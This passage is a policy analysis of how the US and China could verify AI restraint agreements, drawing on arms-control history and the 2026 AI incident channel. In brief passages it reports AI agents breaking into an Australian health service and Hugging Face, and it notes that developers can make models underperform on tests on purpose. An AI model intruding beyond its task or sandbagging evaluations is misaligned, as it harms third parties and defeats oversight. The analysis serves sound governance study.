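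The earlier payoffs give a rough estimate of what waiting is worth. Racing at once after the first alarm is worth 6.8. If an inspection would catch a cheating state 90% of the time and wrongly accuse a complying one 2% of the time, waiting for the inspectors and acting on what they find is worth about 7.8, provided the delay itself does no harm. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the head start a cheating rival gains during the delay would lower the state's payoff by less than about 3.3. That is nearly a quarter of the 14 the state would lose by being left behind altogether rather than racing alongside its rival.

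The inspection is also the step most likely to fail. It needs the consent of every member of the governing council, and the first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would be as ambiguous as any other refusal. An article in War on the Rocks points out that when states limit what inspectors can see, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

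Five days may sound too long, since 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in 1.2. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to be dangerous. It matters more how soon a cheat could finish a dangerous run. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, but two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, so that figure can serve as an illustration. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the run would take this long:

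| Years of further progress | Compute needed (FLOP) | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 3.2 years | 117 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 390 days | 39 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 130 days | 13 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 43 days | 4 days |

At first there would be time for a week of questions and inspections. After three years, the larger cluster could finish the run before the rival's explanation was due. A single discovery can also eliminate that time all at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

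Scher and colleagues say that even the five-day deadline may have to be shortened. But that would give a government less time to find out what happened before it has to answer, which is a problem especially if the chips belong to a smuggler.

### Would a compute limit still mean anything?

Others share Katzke and Futerman's view that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that rivals can probably see a good deal as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make even projects spread over many sites highly unlikely to stay secret.

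MIRI is promoting a treaty that depends on this being true, so its confidence needs checking. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory and also want such treaties to be enforceable, are less confident. They conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. They say that even now nobody can completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

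If efficiency improves threefold each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in two years and 100 in a little over four. Satellites would then be of little use for detecting this work, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a project spread across small clusters. If the limit stayed at 10^24 FLOP, a state could also build something dangerous without breaking it, which better detection can't solve. Its rival could then be mistaken in feeling safe, even after correctly concluding that the state was complying.

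Scher and colleagues accept the threefold estimate, so their draft treaty bans research as well as large training runs and lets the treaty's technical body lower the limit. Optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about whether governments could enforce the research ban.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to keep track of many of them. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI. Signs of a breach would be even harder to interpret than signs of a secret training run, because a researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project or just be obeying the ban.

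*The Closing Window* (2026) examines a treaty based on the MIRI draft and argues that governments would find it far easier to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model than to control one that already existed. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to check what chips were running as well as what they were training, even in small clusters. The same chips and the same model might do permitted work one hour and prohibited research the next.

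In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. That judgement is now more than a year old. If it no longer holds, a state could make dangerous progress without starting a prohibited training run, and counting training runs would not reveal it.

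## Which kinds of transparency correct misperception

When a rival wrongly suspects a government of breaking an AI limit, the government can often clear itself by disclosing more. What it should disclose depends on which mistake the rival has made. The wrong disclosure can leave the mistake uncorrected or reveal a secret needlessly.

### Proving compliance and showing capability

Compliance verification means collecting evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific rule. For example, inspectors might check that a cluster of chips has run no training above the agreed limit. They need access to the chips and their records, and they report to the other parties. They can correct mistaken beliefs about compliance without learning how good anyone's models are.

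Reassurance transparency is disclosure meant to show capability or peaceful intention, whether or not a rule requires it. A company that publishes a model's weights can correct errors about present capability by showing everyone what the model can do. Production plans and factory figures can improve forecasts, although the rival may later change its plans. Disclosure corrects an error about intentions only if a hostile state would lose too much by imitating it, as in Kydd's model of trust.

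Verifying that a state complies with a training limit is different from reassuring its rival. Suppose inspectors confirm that a state has kept every training run under the limit, but it won't say what its armed forces do with the models it already has. Its rival may still have good reason to be afraid. Another state might publish its best commercial models and welcome foreign scientists while it trains a larger model at a secret site. Its rival would wrongly feel safe.

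An inspection that reassures a rival can also expose secrets to it. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they accepted that the same inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

Neither kind of disclosure shows a state how its rival sees it. A state that is wrong about this can correct the error only if the rival shares its estimate of that state, which governments rarely do.

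### Why inspections are hard to accept

Arms cost money, so a state that could prove it wasn't arming should usually gain by proving it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the proof is often too dangerous to give. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The effort costs k, success would gain the cheat G, and exposure would cost it S, the benefits of the agreement. If we leave out their discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay when

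[λ + τ(1−λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The term in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, because in the model a new weapon also becomes known once it works. For illustration, if λ is 0.1, k is 2, S is 20 and G is 120, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If G rises to 160, it has to catch at least 67%. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

The agreement must also be safe for the inspected state. Suppose the inspecting state can get at most 60 from an agreement, and that attacking or out-arming its rival would be worth 50 without inspections. Suppose also that each extra ten percentage points of detection reveals enough to add 2 to that value. The inspecting state would then do better to exploit what it had learned once τ passed 50%. With G at 120, an agreement is possible if monitoring catches between 44% and 50% of efforts. If each ten points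 adds 4 instead of 2, the upper limit falls to 25%, which is below the 44% minimum, so no level of inspection satisfies both states.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however large the prize for cheating, because monitoring could be made good enough to remove the temptation. This bears on the argument that superintelligence is too valuable for any state to give up, because in their model a valuable prize prevents an agreement only when proof of restraint also reveals other information.

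The proof assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results, though a higher rate makes an agreement harder to sustain. In the earlier AI example, which used an illustrative rate of 10% a year, one alarm was enough to end an agreement that the rival was probably keeping.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed almost exactly the inspections that endangered him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although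 some of their own analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting Saddam instead.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because inspectors would see how low its stocks were, which the head of the navy called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the French might have stopped believing the promise if they had known about the shortage. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the great powers limited them without inspectors.

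Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending was caused by fear of inspection. Governments may also not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are seriously open to one.

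Officials can also exaggerate the danger of being inspected. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly because it would expose waste and incompetence, and overruled the generals.

### Telling a weapon from a product

Some technologies make this problem much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) assesses 24 weapons technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. It judges the first by how the technology looks, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. When a technology is widely used, inspectors see many things unrelated to the agreement.

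| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspectors or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

Spacecraft moved into a "dead zone" for arms control as their peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart. In 1967 the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because few satellites existed and their purposes were fairly clear. Ten years later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans could find no good way to prove that it wasn't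 one. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category. To identify a military system, an inspector might have to read its code, which could reveal a great deal about other systems. But AI isn't one of their 24 cases, and they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, so they are extrapolating to AI from other technologies. They also have military applications in mind, and a limit on large training runs poses a different problem.

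Inspectors can recognise a data centre with 100,000 chips far more easily than a germ laboratory, but it's much harder for them to tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a model.

The risk that inspections will expose secrets is mixed too. Companies own most of the large sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites that play no part in national security to be relatively safe to inspect. But these company sites may also hold customers' data, trade secrets and work for the armed forces. They also hold the weights of the company's models, and an inspector who copied those would take the capability itself, which a nuclear inspector can't do with a reactor.

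Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion from Vaynman and Volpe. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which verification has worked best. This argument fits a government project at its own site much better than it fits a company that develops its next product on the same chips that run its current one.

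A treaty could make their description more accurate by separating the two, for example by allowing large training runs only at designated sites. That would reduce companies' flexibility and cost them money. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme version of this approach, in which the powers of the 1930s would have banned all motor vehicles so that nobody could hide military vehicles among civilian ones. The draft AI treaty that requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing is a milder version.

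Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict how others use a capability that is too hard to monitor. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

### Open Skies, refused and accepted

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. The plan, known as Open Skies, did not limit any weapons, so its transparency served only to reassure.

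Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction that evening as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragments of information that each side's spies already had. He also objected that the plan left armaments as they were and might even let them grow. Eisenhower replied that the plan would dispel the fear of surprise attack. He told Marshal Zhukov that Zhukov would surely have given many roubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

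Khrushchev also called the proposal propaganda, Eisenhower told his advisers a week later (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955). The charge had some basis, since *Open Skies*, a study of the 1955 proposal, describes it as partly a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament, and Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would refuse. But he had also told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet inspection plan if the Soviets accepted his.

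The offer gave both sides the same terms, but the United States would have learned more from it because much about the American armed forces was already public. American flights would also have exposed how few heavy bombers the Soviets had, and Soviet leaders preferred to be overestimated. The White House could have published photographs taken with Soviet consent, and those photographs could have corrected the bomber forecasts earlier.

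Twenty-four countries revived the idea after the Cold War in the *Treaty on Open Skies*, which they signed in March 1992 and which took effect in 2002. Each member must accept a quota of flights over its territory and may make no more flights than that itself. According to the OSCE, the European security organisation, members negotiate the allocation every autumn.

The negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty carefully limited what the aircraft could see. Cameras may resolve detail no finer than 30 centimetres, and radar no finer than three metres. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members. On the way to and from the agreed route, the sensors are covered, and the crew can open the covers only from outside the aircraft. Equipment for intercepting radio signals is forbidden. When the observing country brings its own aircraft, an official from the observed country flies on it. The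 sensors must still be able to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observing and observed countries both receive the data from each flight, and other members can buy copies (Congressional Research Service, 2019). By October 2019 the 34 members had made 1,500 flights. When the United States signed, most analysts thought the flights would add little to what its satellites already showed (Congressional Research Service, 2016). But most other members had no such satellites, and after 2014 the flights gave them more information about Russian forces near Ukraine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the pictures were less sharp than commercially available images.

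The treaty's main advantage over satellites was therefore that both sides held the same photograph. A government can more easily doubt a rival's secret evidence than a picture its own officer watched someone take. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, rivals also recover from misleading evidence more easily when both have seen it.

Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty could not show what a government meant to do with its forces. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

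### Lists, notices and inspections

The nuclear missile treaties set limits, so their designers concentrated on verifying compliance. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space-launch sites, but agreed to one in 1972 without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more of the credit to changes in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets.

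Satellites alone couldn't verify the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, because those missiles were carried on vehicles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, the Americans devised a sensor for a factory that made both banned and permitted missiles. It could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The treaty also ended inspections after a set period. American officials knew that this system could miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough.

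New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how the usual transparency measures work together. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with locations. Between exchanges, each notified the other when it moved or scrapped any of them. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that only their number showed.

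The list makes the inspections much more powerful because a single missile in the wrong place becomes evidence of a breach, whereas inspectors without a list would learn only that the missile exists. A cheat therefore has to keep every illegal weapon away from every place an inspector might choose.

These arrangements depend on political consent, which governments can withdraw for unrelated reasons. The United States and Russia extended New START for five years from February 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the data exchanges and inspections in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits. American satellites could still count silos, but inspectors could no longer check how many warheads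 a missile carried.

### Seven measures for AI

No AI agreement has anything like this system. Researchers and governments have proposed or tried pieces of it, and each piece deals with a different error.

| Measure | Error it mainly corrects | What it leaves unknown | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | Compliance, future capability | Hidden chips, and what declared chips are doing | Well-tested model in arms treaties, untried between AI rivals |
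| Agreed benchmarks | Present capability | Models that nobody submits, and abilities that a developer hides | Good tests exist, but no agreed US–Chinese set |
| Joint testing of models | Present capability | Models that nobody submits | Allies do it |
| Shared incident reports | Intentions | Incidents that go unnoticed or unreported | Early |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Present and future capability | Work at other sites | In use by some companies in limited forms, but not across rival states |
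| Hardware-based checks | Compliance | Chips without the hardware | Mostly at the design stage |
| Joint technical panel | Future capability, and how each side sees the other | Whatever governments keep from it | Partial precedents |

**Declared compute** would work like the missile lists. Each state would register its large clusters, and inspectors would visit a selection and compare the totals with chip makers' sales records. This could prevent false alarms over chips that are merely in an unexpected place. It would also reveal how strong each country is. If Chinese companies are as short of computing power as outside estimates suggest, an honest declaration would confirm the shortage. Declared chips would still need monitoring, and Barnett and Scher listed how to do this during a halt as an open research question in 2025.

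With **agreed benchmarks**, the parties would settle the questions and scoring before anyone saw the results, and a neutral body would hold the questions. This might have avoided the dispute over how far DeepSeek V4 trailed American models. But a test shows only the minimum a model can do. A developer can make a model do worse on purpose or submit an old one. Benchmarks are therefore better at proving that a developer has reached a certain capability than at proving that it has gone no further, which a party to a restraint agreement often needs to do.

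**Joint testing** lets both sides watch the same model attempt the same tasks. American and British testers did this with Kimi K3, though they were allies and anyone could download the model. Rivals have shared more dangerous measurements, as when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. The United States and China could begin with models that are already public, which carries less risk. Tests of hacking ability would need more care, because observers would learn how to break into a system by watching a model do it.

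**Incident reports** may be the easiest kind of transparency to start. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network during an experiment, the victim might take it for an attack, and a prompt admission could correct the mistake. An admission is more believable than a promise of good intentions because it embarrasses the government that makes it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such incidents. The weakness of any such system is that a government that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or someone chose not to report it.

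**Embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside a company for months, may learn about things that outside tests miss, such as unreleased models, training plans and how much AI contributes to the research. This is the information about American companies that Chinese officials most lack, and that companies and governments most want to protect. American companies have let outside groups test some models before release, but an evaluator who answers only to the company or its own government does little to reassure a foreign government.

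Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral monitor that reports only whether each party is complying. In principle this avoids the problem, but both sides must believe that the monitor is impartial and that spies can't get at what it knows. The CIA's use of inspections in Iraq gives states reason to doubt that the monitor's information would be safe from spies.

**Hardware-based checks** are meant to do the same thing without a human intermediary. Aarne and Petrie propose a processor attached to each AI chip that would certify that the chip had been used within the rules, without revealing the model or the data. This design resembles the missile-factory sensor and comes closer than any other measure to the case in which Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible.

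Both governments would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could build its own version, and every chip would carry both and lock if their outputs differed. International staff would watch the factories, and testers would take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

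If inspectors examined one device in 1,000 and could always recognise a compromised one, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance would be over 99% if 5,000 devices were compromised, but under 10% if only 100 were. Sampling therefore offers good protection against a large illegal training run, which needs many chips. It offers almost none against model theft, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough.

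They believe that engineers could expand a basic version fairly quickly, but that existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for rivals to rely on. Protection against physical tampering is the least developed part. Someone also has to find the chips that don't have the processor, so the proposal includes a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres.

**A joint technical panel** would bring American and Chinese specialists together to estimate what AI can do now and what it may do soon. It could publish a worst case and a most likely case side by side, with dissents, so that readers couldn't mistake one for the other. It is the only one of the seven measures that would routinely show each government what the other believes. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, is a partial precedent, but it relies mostly on published evidence.

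The choice of members would matter a great deal, as it did with Team B. An AI panel would have less evidence to check than the seismologists who studied the tremor near Novaya Zemlya, because the most important models are secret. The panel might also first have to agree on how to measure the American lead, which Barnett and Scher list as an open question.

### When disclosure backfires or fails to convince

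Disclosure may show two rivals that they are nearly level, and in some of the formal models this makes each take more risks to win. Checks that report only compliance avoid this problem, because an inspector can confirm that a training run stayed under the limit without revealing how capable either side's models are. States could also sign an agreement first and compare capabilities later, when neither is free to race, but if the agreement collapsed, both would still know what they had learned. No treaty can hide a close race that is already visible in published AI models.

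A state may also fear that openness will expose its weaknesses, as the Soviet Union did in 1955 and Britain did between the wars. The factory sensor, the covered warheads and the proposed processor all address this fear by revealing one fact and hiding the rest. They can't help when that fact is itself the weakness, since a country with few chips can't declare how many it has without revealing the shortage. If it refuses, its rival may conclude that it has something to hide, as the Americans did with Iraq.

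Staged disclosure is easier to guard against than a hidden site. The Soviet health minister came away unconvinced from his 1972 tour of American laboratories, where the host chose what he saw. In the missile inspections, the visitors decided what to inspect. AI inspectors could likewise pick the data centre and the records at short notice, and developers could register a digital fingerprint of a model before a test so that nobody could swap the model afterwards. Independent evidence also helps, as foreign seismic recordings did in checking the bomb yields the Soviets published. These measures don't expose a site that inspectors have no reason to visit.

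People who expect the worst are the hardest to convince. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington tends to ignore violations to protect the arms control process, and that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of what the institute fears, so answering this view requires better evidence, not just reassurance.

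Whether a clean inspection can reassure a sceptic depends on what he thinks a cheat could hide. Suppose he puts the chance that the rival is complying at 50%, and believes that an inspection would catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse 2% of honest states. A clean inspection should then raise his estimate to about 91%, above the 87.5% threshold in the first example. If he thinks a cheat would pass as easily as an honest state, it should leave his estimate at 50%.

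Negotiators can ask sceptics in advance what evidence would change their minds, and let them choose some of the inspection sites. This may persuade someone who doubts the inspectors, but not someone who treats every clean result as a sign of better concealment. Such a person in effect sets the chance of compliance at zero, and will accept restraint only if holding back while the rival cheats would be no worse than both sides racing (S ≥ P). That condition nearly held for the limit on nuclear tests, but it would be much harder to meet for a technology that might give a cheater a decisive advantage.

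## The US–China dialogue and incident channel on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government has agreed to slow development, so they have no restraint agreement to verify or break. The channel could still keep a government from mistaking another country's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

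### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

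The Trump administration took up the subject again through economic officials. In September 2026, teams led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line, and that he hoped to begin work on a shared view of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state hackers (Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

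Trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention, but they also negotiate tariffs and chip sales. A dispute over either could stop the AI talks, much as the war in Ukraine stopped the exchanges of nuclear data.

Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

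| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | risks and benefits of SI | risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump uses it as another name for AI, but researchers use it in a stricter sense, under which an accident with one of today's models would not be an "SI incident". Neither government has argued for that reading, but they would do better to rule it out before an accident happens.

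On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan, in a speech reported in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list testing or any other specific area of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

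### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

Bessent announced the main result on American television on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These promises differ because the second would let AI run smaller operations by itself.

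Neither promise appears in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both this phrase and Bessent's version. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, or only to a general principle that Bessent then made more specific. If the two governments remember the conversation differently, each could later accuse the other of breaking a promise it doesn't think it made.

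Trump said the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

It is not clear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. But on 3 December *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count their conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent said in September that senior officials would next discuss AI there.

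### What the channel would carry

Bessent described a direct channel for either government to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In one such incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

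Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was a company's mistake or an American intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. Xiao writes in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that AI systems act so fast that officials would have little time to determine whether they were under attack.

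Neither government has announced who will staff the channel. The choice matters because a diplomat can pass on a denial, but only someone with access to an AI company's records can explain what its model did. The channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

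The two governments haven't publicly defined a serious incident either. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in the same Straits Times article, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. A narrow definition would leave out events that could frighten the other side, while a broad one would produce so many alerts that officials might stop taking them seriously.

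It is also unclear what should follow an alert. The sender might have to hand over records or shut the model down, and the receiver might have to hold off retaliating for a fixed time. Bessent has not explained whether a government that discovers an intrusion can use the channel to ask about it, rather than wait for a warning. The ability to ask would have been useful in the Australian case, because a government often doesn't know what a private company's models are doing.

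The company whose AI causes an incident may not know about it either. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so nobody had a warning to send through a channel between governments during the week of the attack.

The American and Chinese armed forces review their agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft every year, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two governments have published no equivalent rules for AI.

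### How much a warning could prove

A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the other side has noticed anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a government detects an intrusion by an AI system and at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that a foreign government would send a warning before the discovery in 50% of accidents but only 2% of attacks, since warning of an attack would expose it.

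If a warning came first, the probability that the intrusion was an accident is about 96%. If none came, it is about 34%. If the other government says only afterwards that it was an accident, the probability rises only to about 38%, assuming that innocent governments would say this 95% of the time and guilty ones 80%.

In this example, a channel could also make matters worse. Without one, nobody would expect a warning, so silence would leave the probability at 50%. Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious even if the other government hasn't learned what its company's model did. Records that investigators can check would help in that case, since they would be harder for an attacker to fake than a denial.

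### What it could not correct

The channel could do little to reveal secret progress, because neither government has promised to report successful training runs, which don't count as incidents. A state could warn its rival of every accident and still hide a model far more advanced than any it had released.

An incident report may reveal some of a country's AI progress to its rival. If a company's unreleased model breaks out of a secure test and into a foreign network, an honest account would show the rival how good the model is at hacking. That gives governments a reason to report late, or to leave out the details that would make the report convincing.

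The channel would also reveal little about intentions. A government that admits an embarrassing accident shows that it wants to avoid a war over the accident, but a government racing for a decisive advantage would want to avoid that war too. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy.

The talks may depend on an estimate of the capability gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. If Chan is right, another strong Chinese model could weaken support for the dialogue in Washington, even if part of its apparent progress came from a favorable choice of tests.

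### Calls to slow down, and the replies

Much of the pressure for a slowdown comes from people who build AI systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though the letter doesn't explain how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, and Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the letter and backs its aim. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays urging more caution.

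The American government has rejected a pause. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." After meeting He Lifeng, he added that AI companies were free to slow down, but a company that does so alone has no promise that its American or Chinese rivals will slow down too.

Bessent's reason, taken literally, is a belief about China, so proof that China would pause could change American policy. Trump's remarks suggest a simpler motive, which is to win. He said on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)), and a president who wants above all to win might race even if he were certain that China would hold back. An offer of a joint, verified slowdown would help show whether that belief or the wish to win explains American policy.

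At a forum in Hong Kong, prominent Chinese academics and government advisers also opposed slowing down, though Kanchwala's headline calls them "Chinese leaders". Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes first. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. These remarks are good clues to what Beijing hears from its advisers, but they don't establish how it would respond to an American offer.

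The two sides may also be closer than the word "slowdown" suggests. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gao would accept limits on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. The staff letter is mainly about AI that automates AI development, which could include the systems Gao would limit. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said AI had already begun to improve itself.

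The chip restrictions make an American proposal harder for Beijing to trust. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. American officials can reply that they are denying chips to a rival whose models hackers already use. Both accounts fit the restrictions of 16 November, so Beijing can't tell from the restrictions alone what Washington would do if China agreed to slow down.

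### Proposals for the next step

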